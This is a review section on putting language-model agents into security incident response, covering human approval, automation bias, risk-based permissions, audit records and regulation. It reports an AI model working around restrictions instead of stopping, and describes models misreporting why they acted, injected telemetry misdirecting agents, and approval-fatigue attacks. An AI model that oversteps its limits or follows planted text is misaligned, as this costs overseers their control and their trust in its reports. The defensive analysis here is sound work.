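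However, the economic model assumes that the final work is as good as a human analyst's. That is reasonable when people find and correct the language model's mistakes, but much less so when nobody checks its work. An undetected intrusion could cost more than years of saved salaries. The simulations also leave out carrying out containment, eradication and recovery, so they provide no financial case for automating those stages.

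### Outcomes of real incidents

The field studies give little support to the more ambitious laboratory claims, mainly because they examine different tasks. STAIR and the digital-twin planner repaired compromised machines, while eSentire's analysts used a language model to explain commands and edit text. Bono and colleagues' data on alerts and reopenings come closest to measuring the results of real incidents. None of the studies tracks whether the intruder was fully removed, how much data was lost, or how often a recommended action interrupted a legitimate service.

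Some newer research gets closer to daily practice. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers worked as analysts in a SOC, deployed an agent they had built and observed how analysts there used it. CSIRO plans to follow its study at eSentire with two years of usage data and an analysis of the analysts' experiences. Both approaches can show why people accept or ignore a model's advice, which query logs alone cannot, but neither is designed mainly to test whether the advice led to better recoveries.

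A SOC could measure this by randomly assigning incidents, rather than analysts, to be handled with or without the model's recommendations. Weeks later, investigators who didn't know which incidents had been handled with the recommendations could look for surviving malware, stolen passwords still in use, and machines isolated for no good reason. They would also have to check a sample of the alerts the SOC had closed as harmless, because missed attacks would be among them. Serious intrusions are rare, so several organisations would probably have to pool their incidents to get a clear answer.

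## Human review and approval before a response runs

In discussing their results, Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person validate the planner's actions before execution in most cases, because the planner still hallucinates. This seems to conflict with their rejection of having a security operator assess each action to remove useless ones from a plan, which they say "defeats the purpose of using an LLM in the first place".

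The conflict is smaller than it looks because validating the planner's chosen actions takes less work than filtering all its candidates by hand. The planner generates three candidates for each step, so for the six-step ransomware plan an operator would check six actions instead of 18. But the attacker may stay active while those six actions await approval. The phrase "in most cases" also doesn't specify which actions could skip the check.

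### The case for acting at once

CrowdStrike reported that attackers' average breakout time fell from 48 minutes in 2024, a figure Casoria and colleagues cite, to 29 minutes in 2025. Hammar and colleagues note that a few minutes' delay may be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread. If the approver is asleep or busy with another alert, that time can pass before they open the request.

Attackers also have more automation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agent software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, often with cheap open models. This software is faster and searches more exhaustively than people working without it, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run at scale.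 The exhaustive searching may matter as much to a SOC as the speed, because software that tries every server at once could produce dozens of alerts that need decisions at the same time, and one approver can only take them in turn.

The NCSC is planning a national defence system, Cyber Shield, partly for this reason. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* quotes its warning that attackers could "move at machine speed". Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages agents that may not need human intervention to find weaknesses and defend against them.

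However, the NCSC's November account weakens the argument from speed. The attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, the software is noisy and so easy to detect, and standard security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. An organisation that has already deleted a forgotten access key doesn't need a 27-second response to its theft. The argument still holds, at least for containment, when an intruder is already inside and it is too late for prevention. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be quieter.

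### The case for waiting for a person

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. He points out that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as malware contacting its control server (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often get no such signal, and they act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a patch can take down the remote-access service or a firewall rule can break a business function. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, even though his agency is building Cyber Shield.

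The high rates of wrongful containment in OpenSec support having a person approve a response before it runs. A person may also know things that no log contains, such as that payroll runs tonight. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried that a model might block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server. But ten of the 25 practitioners in that study worked in managed SOCs, which monitor other organisations' networks, and an analyst there may know little more than the model about a customer's payroll. Someone at the customer may be better placed to approve these actions.

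It is easier to automate the knowledge an analyst needs than to automate accountability for the decision. One security chief in the study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The chief said that customers whose files had been encrypted as a result would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology. Requiring a named approver partly settles who is responsible. But if the approver lacks the time or information to refuse, blaming them is unfair and the approval step makes the organisation no safer.

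### What 48 approvals cost

Suppose a security operations center receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real, and a system isolates a machine for 95% of the real alerts and 3% of the false ones. It isolates 19 machines correctly (0.95 × 20) and about 29 wrongly (0.03 × 980). About three in five isolations are therefore wrong, although the system makes the right decision on about 97% of the alerts. Reviewing all 48 isolations at five minutes each would take an approver four hours.

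Four hours is a lot of one analyst's shift, but spending five minutes on each of the 1,000 alerts would take 83 hours. Requiring approval therefore still saves most of the review time, as long as the SOC accepts that nobody looks at the other 952 alerts, one of which is a real attack. Delays are a bigger problem than the total review time. One approver can answer each of the 48 requests within minutes if they arrive evenly over a day, but will finish only five within the average breakout time if they arrive together.

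The assumed 3% matters most, and measured rates vary widely. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigation agent on 475 real alerts and 319 harmless ones. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real alerts but raised false alarms on 85 (27%) of the harmless ones. Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 55 real and 80 false alerts. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 alerts, assuming the system isolates a machine whenever the model judges an alert to be real.

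| Source of the rates | Correct isolations | Wrongful isolations | Time to approve them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 19 | 29 | 4 hours |
| GPT-5, Jajodia and colleagues | 19 | 0 | 1.6 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jajodia and colleagues | 20 | 86 | 9 hours |
| Agent in SIR-Bench | 19 | 261 | 23 hours |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged none of the 80 false alerts, but that sample is too small to justify dropping approval altogether. A model that wrongly flags 3.7% of false alerts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty, and that error rate would mean 36 wrongful isolations here. A SOC would need to test a model on many hundreds of its own false alerts before relying on such a result.

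Experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alerts, according to operational data cited in SIR-Bench. At those rates, an approver in the illustration would approve 16 or 17 of the 19 correct isolations and six to nine of the 29 wrongful ones. Requiring approval would therefore prevent at least 20 wrongful isolations but leave two or three attackers connected. The true result is probably worse, because false alerts that fooled the model are likely to be harder than average to recognise.

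### Checking the diagnosis and authorising the action

Reviewing a diagnosis is separate from approving an action. A reviewer who agrees that a server has the CryptoDefense ransomware must still decide whether to unplug it now, because a correct diagnosis doesn't make every action safe. An uncertain diagnosis can also justify an action that would do little harm if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, if nobody in the company needs to communicate with an outside address, blocking it for an hour on suspicion alone is reasonable.

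The two decisions may also need different people. A security analyst is the right person to judge the Snort alerts, while the owner of the payroll system knows how taking it offline for an hour would affect the organization. If one button covers both decisions, an analyst who is sure about the malware may approve the shutdown without considering payroll.

To decide on the action, the approver needs at least four kinds of information:

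| Information | In the ransomware case |
|---|---|
| Evidence, including what is still unknown | The alert that names CryptoDefense, the outside address, and the fact that nobody knows whether encryption has begun |
| Alternatives | Block only the control server, or isolate the machine as well |
| Expected disruption | Which services run on the server, who uses them and when they next need them |
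| How to undo the action | Reconnect the cable and delete the firewall rule. Nothing undoes a wiped disk |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

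*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a complete description of an action may not include the information needed to judge it. Shutting down one of a company's two login servers is tolerable if the other is running but disastrous if the agent has already shut down the other one, so the approver has to see the earlier steps too. The same paper cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. An approval should cover one exact command on one named machine, and any change to either should require a new request.

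The approver also needs more options than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details or add context before anything runs. An approver could then allow the isolation but postpone it until the payroll run ends at six o'clock.

### How often approvers catch mistakes

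Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis, and reports that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

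The best evidence on security analysts comes from Bono's randomised phishing trial, in which analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were more likely to accept its mistaken "harmless" ones. This happened even though Bono used the common remedy of telling users how accurate the system is. The analysts knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Accepting a verdict that is right 95% of the time is often sensible, so the result doesn't prove the analysts were careless, but it does mean that review by an informed professional may remove few of the remaining errors. The trial covered only emails, however, and an analyst might take more care before disconnecting a server.

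Fatigue could weaken review further. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred, and argues that by the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is primed to approve a malicious one. These numbers are illustrative, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A few of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. One manager expected analysts to skip the review once because the tool had worked so far, then keep skipping it until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing the change.

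A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a system should be given more freedom, because exhausted analysts may approve responses without checking them. In a case study by Mohsin and colleagues, analysts' trust in an assistant called CyberAlly grew as it proved accurate at sorting alerts, and they began intervening only when necessary. That is reasonable if someone measures the accuracy independently instead of counting approvals.

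Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how many bad requests people approve. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the seven (calculated from Yan's totals). Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer requests would probably not have prevented these mistakes. Trained analysts may do better, but a company shouldn't assume that an approval button stops most bad actions.

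Explanations don't reliably help an approver judge an AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A link to the exact log line is therefore more useful to an approver than a fluent paragraph about the attack. In Thurner and colleagues' study, many practitioners wanted reasoning and sources so that they could check the output, but one engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers, and one analyst warned that the cited sources weren't always reliable.

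Another approach is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) cautions that it may make experienced analysts too distrustful of the AI. The ContextBuddy assistant, which helps analysts investigate intrusion alerts, instead shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending a diagnosis. This suits reviewing a diagnosis but is less practical for approving an action, because the system has to propose an action for someone to approve.

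*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how trust signals change analysts' decisions when one kind of error costs much more than the other. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure while the researchers vary the model's reasoning, citations and confidence. The results would inform staffing as well as design, because some practitioners think only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others think junior analysts benefit most from using one. If both are right, the analysts who benefit most from the model are also less able to check it. No published experiment appears to have measured how often security analysts approve a mistaken containment action.

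A SOC can measure how often its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by planting known errors in the agent's output, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If it inserts 20 wrongful isolation requests over a month and its analysts approve eight, their review stops roughly 60% of such mistakes. The software must not carry out the planted requests. The paper also recommends rotating staff, having them practise regularly without AI, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from saying yes. Better procedures may also help. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that a clear structure for investigations and modest process changes measurably improve analysts' consistency. It also concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical SOC work.

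The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. For example, an intruder could set off forty false alarms before making a serious move and count on the analyst to treat the next request as another false alarm.

### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can review a planned response in seconds and doesn't get tired. One engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study described a set-up in which one agent looks for another's mistakes, and IRCopilot's Reflector already does something similar within one system. In Yan's experiment, automatic review by a model blocked about 54% of the agent's unrequested actions, compared with about 60% when a person had to approve each action. On these figures alone, a company might reasonably choose the model for its speed.

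The result for security alerts is less favourable. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had a language model decide which alerts from a detection system an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had evidence of an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue completely.

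At those rates, a model reviewer in the illustration would let through about three of the 29 wrongful isolations, while a human approver might let through six to nine. But the model would also cancel seven to ten of the 19 correct isolations, and the human might cancel only two or three. The comparison is rough because the model was screening alerts rather than approving isolations. Even so, cancelling that many correct isolations would make the model a poor replacement for a person.

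Better design can reduce such errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, an agent that either dismisses an alert or escalates it to an analyst. It missed seven of the 225 attacks among 1,247 alerts. Much of the improvement seems to come from how it searches for evidence. Ten of AIDA's attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing, compared with between 97 and 208 for each of five other approaches. Four of AIDA's seven misses came from those ten, so an empty result remains a good reason to involve a person. The number of missed attacks means little without the number of escalations, since a system that escalated every alert would miss nothing.

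A second model may also make some of the same errors as the first. In Anand and colleagues' test, models from different developers raised some of the same false alarms over suspicious-looking names. A reviewing model from another developer could easily approve isolating a system for the same bad reason. It may also read the same text that the attacker planted. And it can't answer to a hospital's board for approving the shutdown of the hospital's records system.

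The safer arrangement is to let the second model flag isolations but not cancel them. A person reviews each isolation it flags, and the rest run without review. In the illustration, the person would still receive 33 to 36 of the 48 requests, so the second model would save only about one of the four hours of review. It would save more if it flagged fewer of the correct isolations.

### Which actions should wait

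| Arrangement | Delay before the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Until someone answers | Trivial requests bury the important ones |
| A person approves only risky actions | None for low-risk actions | Someone has to judge the risk correctly in advance |
| The action runs unless a person vetoes it | Fixed, such as five minutes | Silence counts as consent |

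Having a person approve every action suits a trial period, when the organisation is still learning what the system does, but it is too slow for routine use during an attack. If each approval took five minutes, approving STAIR's roughly 19 steps per incident would take about 95 minutes. Some of those steps only read logs, so human approval adds little to them.

The best general arrangement is to require approval according to an action's risk. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has also recommended sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Chismon's blog post offers five criteria for judging risk: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one outside address affects little and takes seconds to undo, so it can usually run at once. Resetting every password in the company is predictable but affects everyone. Restarting an infected server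 affects one machine, but the result is hard to predict if dormant malware might start with it. Wiping a disk should always wait for a person, even when the model's confidence is high, because nobody can reverse it.

In Yan's study, a third group of participants set such rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, more than the people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had personally approved 133. A SOC whose policy is mostly "ask an analyst" likewise postpones its decisions until the middle of an incident, when analysts have the least time. It should make as many of these decisions as it can beforehand, including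 some firm refusals.

With a veto delay, the system announces an action, such as isolating a server in five minutes, and goes ahead unless someone on duty stops it. This prevents an absent approver from holding up the response indefinitely. But if nobody is watching, the system acts without review and the attacker gets five extra minutes. Busy analysts may also ignore the countdown, just as they click through approval prompts. No experiment appears to have compared veto delays with ordinary approval for security actions, and Yan's study didn't include them.

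For an action that is easy to undo, it may be better to isolate the machine immediately and have a person confirm or undo this within five minutes. In the illustration, this gives 19 attackers five minutes less and disconnects 29 uncompromised machines for five minutes. It is worth doing if five more minutes of an attacker's access cause, on average, more than about 1.5 times (29 ÷ 19) the harm of five minutes offline. An office laptop probably meets that condition easily, since its owner loses five minutes of work and the attacker could use the time to spread ransomware. A payroll server on payday may not meet it. With the false-alarm rate from SIR-Bench, the required ratio rises to about 13, and isolating even laptops becomes harder to justify.

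This arrangement depends on someone checking within five minutes. If no analyst works the night shift, a wrongly isolated laptop stays offline for hours, until morning. The organisation then has to weigh a night of lost work against what an intruder could do before the first analyst arrives, and it may reasonably decide differently for a laptop than for the machine that runs a hospital ward.

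## Limits on the system's powers and the record it leaves

Letting a system isolate a machine first and ask a person afterwards is reasonable only if the person can reverse the action. The six steps of the ransomware plan differ a great deal in this respect, so a single permission for all of them would be too loose for some or too strict for others:

| Step | Can responders undo it? | Reasonable permission |
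|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the server, block the control server | Yes, within minutes, apart from the interruption itself | Automatic for ordinary machines, approval for critical ones |
| Search the switch's traffic | Nothing to undo | Automatic, with read-only access |
| Copy the disk | Nothing to undo, but the copy holds private data | Automatic, to approved storage only |
| Wipe the disk | No | A named person, after software has verified the copy |
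| Replace Windows XP | With difficulty, and old programs may stop working | The system's owner, after a trial on one machine |
| Restore from backup and reconnect | Partly, since restoring can overwrite newer data | A named person |

In the reference plan of Hammar and colleagues, a person unplugs the server's Ethernet cable. A response system would instead disable the server's port on the switch, which someone can reverse remotely. The program that wipes the disk should not start until it finds a copy whose hash matches the disk's. If the model tries to wipe the disk before copying it, the mistake will delay the response but destroy no data.

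An action can be easy to reverse but have effects that are hard to undo. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. In April 2010, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus and quarantine it. Affected Windows XP machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so administrators often couldn't send them the repair.

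Neither failure involved a language model, but a response system with the same reach could do similar damage by running one bad command everywhere. An organisation should try an action on a few machines first, and it must be able to undo the action without relying on a network connection that the action may have cut.

### What bounded scope means in practice

The broadest official advice on limiting agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents in general and reports no tests of its recommendations. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built several such limits into a working response system, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026). The table separates limits that researchers have tried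 from those that have only been recommended.

| Limit | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for reading and acting | The part that reads Snort alerts can't change the firewall | Recommendation only |
| A list of permitted actions | The system can block an address but has no command for wiping a disk | Koutidis and colleagues checked 41 proposals but ran none; STAIR ran a fixed set of operations in test networks |
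| Protected assets | Isolating a login server always needs approval | Recommendation only |
| A cap on machines affected | At most five isolations an hour | Koutidis and colleagues built a similar cap but report no test of it |
| Expiry times | A block on an address ends after an hour unless someone renews it | Recommendation for credentials and delegated powers |
| Tested rollback | Staff regularly practise reconnecting an isolated server | Some tests on agents' own files and memory |
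| An independent stop control | An analyst can revoke the system's credentials from a separate account | Recommendation only |

In the system of Koutidis and colleagues, the model can't write commands. It picks one of six kinds of action, such as blocking an address, killing a process or disabling a user account, and names the target. A separate program checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format. It then fills in a prepared command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters before sending it to the machine. One of the six kinds is deleting a file, so an allowed action may not be reversible.

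The researchers staged three attacks, which produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions in response. For a password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For an attack that opened a remote shell, its only proposal was to kill a process, but it took the target from the wrong field of the alert. For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

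Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their limits contained both kinds of error. That is fair for the process, because the format check would have rejected the target, but the four address blocks would have passed every check and left the intruder with a working account. The system was also in a manual mode that required approval for all 41 actions, and none of them ran. The test is good evidence that a fixed list stops a model from inventing commands, but weak evidence about the harm that permitted commands can do. Protected assets also need their own list, because a format check alone would accept the address of the company's login server.

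A cap of five machine isolations an hour would limit the damage if a model misread activity on a busy night, but ransomware can reach forty machines in that time, and the cap would then restrict a correct response. An intruder who knew about the cap could also use it up by triggering false alarms. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a person who can raise it.

Expiry times suit some actions better than others. If a block on an outside address expires after an hour, a wrong block stops doing harm even if nobody notices it, and the SOC can renew a correct one. Isolation of a machine should last until a person lifts it, because an expiry at 3 a.m. might reconnect an infected machine with nobody watching. Credentials should expire quickly, because a stolen one is far less useful to an intruder if it lasts ten minutes rather than a year. ASD's ACSC also warns against checking permissions only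 at start-up, since an agent could then keep using a permission after someone withdraws it.

Staff need to be able to stop the agent even when it is malfunctioning. A stop instruction that the model must read and follow could fail because of the same fault that made stopping it necessary. Revoking the agent's credentials works regardless of what the model outputs next. But a sudden stop can leave a server wiped and not yet restored, so staff need a record of how far the system got and a procedure for finishing by hand.

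### Rolling back an agent

Returning an agent to an earlier state is harder than reversing a firewall rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several ways such a rollback can be incomplete. Deleting the last few turns of the agent's conversation doesn't restore a file the agent changed during those turns. Restoring files and processes from a checkpoint fixes this on the local machine, but it can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

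The server that runs the model can also keep calculations from the abandoned attempt in a store called the KV cache. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the model's input. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open between turns.

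An approval can remain usable after a rollback. If a person authorises one restart and the agent then crashes, resumes from an earlier state and tries again, it may restart the server twice on the same approval. To prevent this, a separate program can count the actions taken under each approval and keep that count where a rollback can't reset it.

### Why the limits must hold outside the model

Building all these limits into separate software would cost more than writing them into the model's instructions, but it would be much safer, because a response system reads text that the attacker can write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that the attacker partly authors. A cloud provider records when a request arrived, but the person making the request chooses some of the text in it, and an accurate log keeps that text word for word. The paper recommends separating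 the fields the provider records from those the requester writes, limiting the length of the requester's fields, and marking them as data before a model reads them.

Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which misleading telemetry led agents that run IT systems to compromise those systems. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance, but this result covers only the attacks in that study.

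The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether a system's logs, performance measurements and request records agree. It cautions that these sources can agree and still be wrong, for example because they share the same fault.

Filters that look for manipulated text add another layer of protection. Koutidis and colleagues put a filter built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit in front of their model. The filter caught 189 of 200 manipulated inputs, whereas the model alone recognised 50. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines and added a median delay of 14 seconds.

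That is a large improvement, but an intruder can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 94.5% chance of being caught, an intruder who made ten attempts would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The manipulated inputs also came from general collections of harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about text written to misdirect a responder.

Prompt injection means planting text that a model treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and considers the risk impossible to eliminate. It rightly advises developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the system's tools. If the system is an incident responder with administrator rights across a company,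 that worst case would be as bad as the intrusion it was meant to stop.

The NCSC also advises that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Anyone who can write to the logs is arguably such a party, so applying the rule strictly would leave a model that reads them with almost no power to act. Separate credentials are a practical way to apply the rule, and ASD's ACSC suggests distinct "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The reader could examine the logs and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as an address and a proposed action. A manipulated reader could still pass on the wrong address, so the actuator needs its own limits.

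Models can also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Written rules are useful, but a program needs to enforce them. *IRSDA* (Panigrahi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a response assistant with a database of "rules of engagement", which define when it may respond and which actions are too dangerous. The assistant retrieves these rules to ground the model's output, and the paper demonstrates the assistant in one case study. Retrieving a rule makes a good proposal more likely, but the model can still propose an action that breaks the rule.

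Agents can also lose rules. They often summarise a long history to shorten it, and in a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia the summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another study, 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the surrounding software. If an analyst tells an agent at the start of an incident to leave the payroll server alone, that instruction may be gone by the time the agent reaches it, while a list of protected assets in the firewall software would still be there.

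### What the audit record should contain

When a limit fails or a permitted action does harm, investigators need to find out what happened. A list of the commands that ran isn't enough, because it leaves out what led to them. A useful record has at least eight parts:

| Part | Entry in the ransomware case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The Snort alerts exactly as the model received them, with their sources |
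| Model and prompt version | The model, its settings and the full instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The threat report on CryptoDefense, in the version the model read |
| Proposal | Isolate the server, with the model's stated reason |
| Approver | Who approved it, when, and what their screen displayed, or the rule that allowed it without approval |
| Command | The exact command, the target and the credential used |
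| Observed effect | Whether contact with the control server stopped, and which services went down |
| Reversal | Who reconnected the server, when, and whether it worked |

Existing logs often lack information needed to check whether an agent broke its rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a program that checks for rule violations. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program wrongly flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

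They also tested how much a fuller record helps. Their record tracks information as it moves between the agent's input, its memory and the outside world, and notes where each piece came from. They collected 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault, and tried to trace each fault to the step that caused it. The full record led to the right step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs, compared with 20 for a log of tool calls alone and 13 for a record in a standard tracing format. Removing the fields that link each output to its inputs reduced the full record's total to 58.

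Shah and Kathrotia chose six kinds of fault that their record was designed to expose, so it is unlikely to explain 98% of real failures. The comparison is still useful because the faults are plausible. In the ransomware case, a log of tool calls would show the command that isolated a server, but might not show that the agent issued it because of a false note it had saved a week earlier.

Such records averaged 524 bytes each and took well under a thousandth of a second to write. These figures exclude the original logs and documents, which the organisation has to store separately.

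The record also needs protection from the agent and from any intruder who takes control of the agent. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to every later one. Someone who can rewrite the whole store could recompute the chain, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that person can't reach. A hash chain also can't reveal an action the system never logged.

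ASD's ACSC advises giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. In its example, an agent that installs security updates has broad access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Separate software should therefore write the audit record, and the agent should be unable to change it.

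### Why the model's explanation isn't proof

The record should include the model's stated reason, but investigators shouldn't treat that reason as the cause of the action. A model produces an explanation by generating likely text, as it does all its output, so the explanation may omit whatever changed its decision. For example, a model might isolate a server because of a sentence that an intruder planted in a web log, but cite the CryptoDefense alert, a good reason that would satisfy most reviewers. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they use ordinary code to write their records.

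A better way to look for the cause is to repeat the decision. Because the model's answers vary, investigators can run it, say, twenty times with the suspicious sentence in the input and twenty times without it. If the model proposes isolation in nearly every run with the sentence and hardly ever without it, the sentence probably mattered. Investigators can do this only if the record holds the exact inputs, instructions and settings. They also need the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired if the organisation rents it over the internet.

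Linking a model's findings to evidence lets a reviewer confirm that the evidence exists, but it doesn't establish why the model reached its conclusions. In *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed a simulated password-guessing attack, found weaknesses in the company's security policy, and linked each weakness to particular log events and policy clauses. The study covered only this one case.

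### Privacy and evidence

A full audit record collects some of the most sensitive data in the company. Logs can contain passwords, internal addresses and details of what employees were doing, and Oh and colleagues warn that organisations need to handle such data securely when they connect it to an outside provider's model. Koutidis and colleagues' system also screens the model's answers for personal data and internal addresses, though they report no separate measurements of how well this works. Screening answers can't keep a password from an outside provider, because the provider has already received the log. To prevent that, the organisation has to remove the password before sending the log or run the model on its own machines.

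Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing keyed hashes of identifiers in the main record and the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. An ordinary hash of an email address offers little privacy, because anyone with a staff list can hash every address and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret, so the staff list alone is not enough to find a match. Most people using the record could then follow an incident without reading employees' messages, and investigators could request the originals.

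Evidence for a court or an insurer needs more care, because an agent changes an infected server by logging in to it. Its commands create new log entries and may overwrite traces of the intruder in memory. The audit record should make it possible to tell the responder's traces from the attacker's. Where time allows, the agent should examine a copy of the disk and leave the original untouched. The organisation should record the copy's hash, where it is kept and everyone who has had access to it. A model's summary of the disk can guide an investigator but cannot replace the disk as evidence.

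### What official guidance and law require

Advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter than most of the research. They recommend that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and they want a person to approve any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Read literally, this advice would let an agent collect logs or block an outside address, but it leaves little room for an agent to isolate production servers on its own.

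Guidance on older automation supports the same conclusion. ASD's ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) says that automatic playbook actions streamline the response but don't replace human responders. In related guidance, ASD's ACSC (2025) warns that a SOAR platform may significantly disrupt services if it acts on normal activity. The same risk applies whether a playbook or a language model chose the action.

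In NIST's incident response guide, Nelson and colleagues ask responders to record their actions during an investigation and to preserve the integrity and origin of those records. The guide sets no specific rules for language-model agents, but these requests apply equally well to actions by software. For industrial control systems, where a wrong command can stop a physical process, Koutidis and colleagues note that a separate NIST guide limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted.

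The EU's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to override it and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Under recital 55, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so the list may not cover a response agent at a power company or a data centre.

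Most SOC tools therefore probably fall outside the oversight rules. A recital guides interpretation but isn't itself binding, so tools with a second purpose need closer examination. A tool that also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, for example, could fall under the Act's employment category. In any case, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

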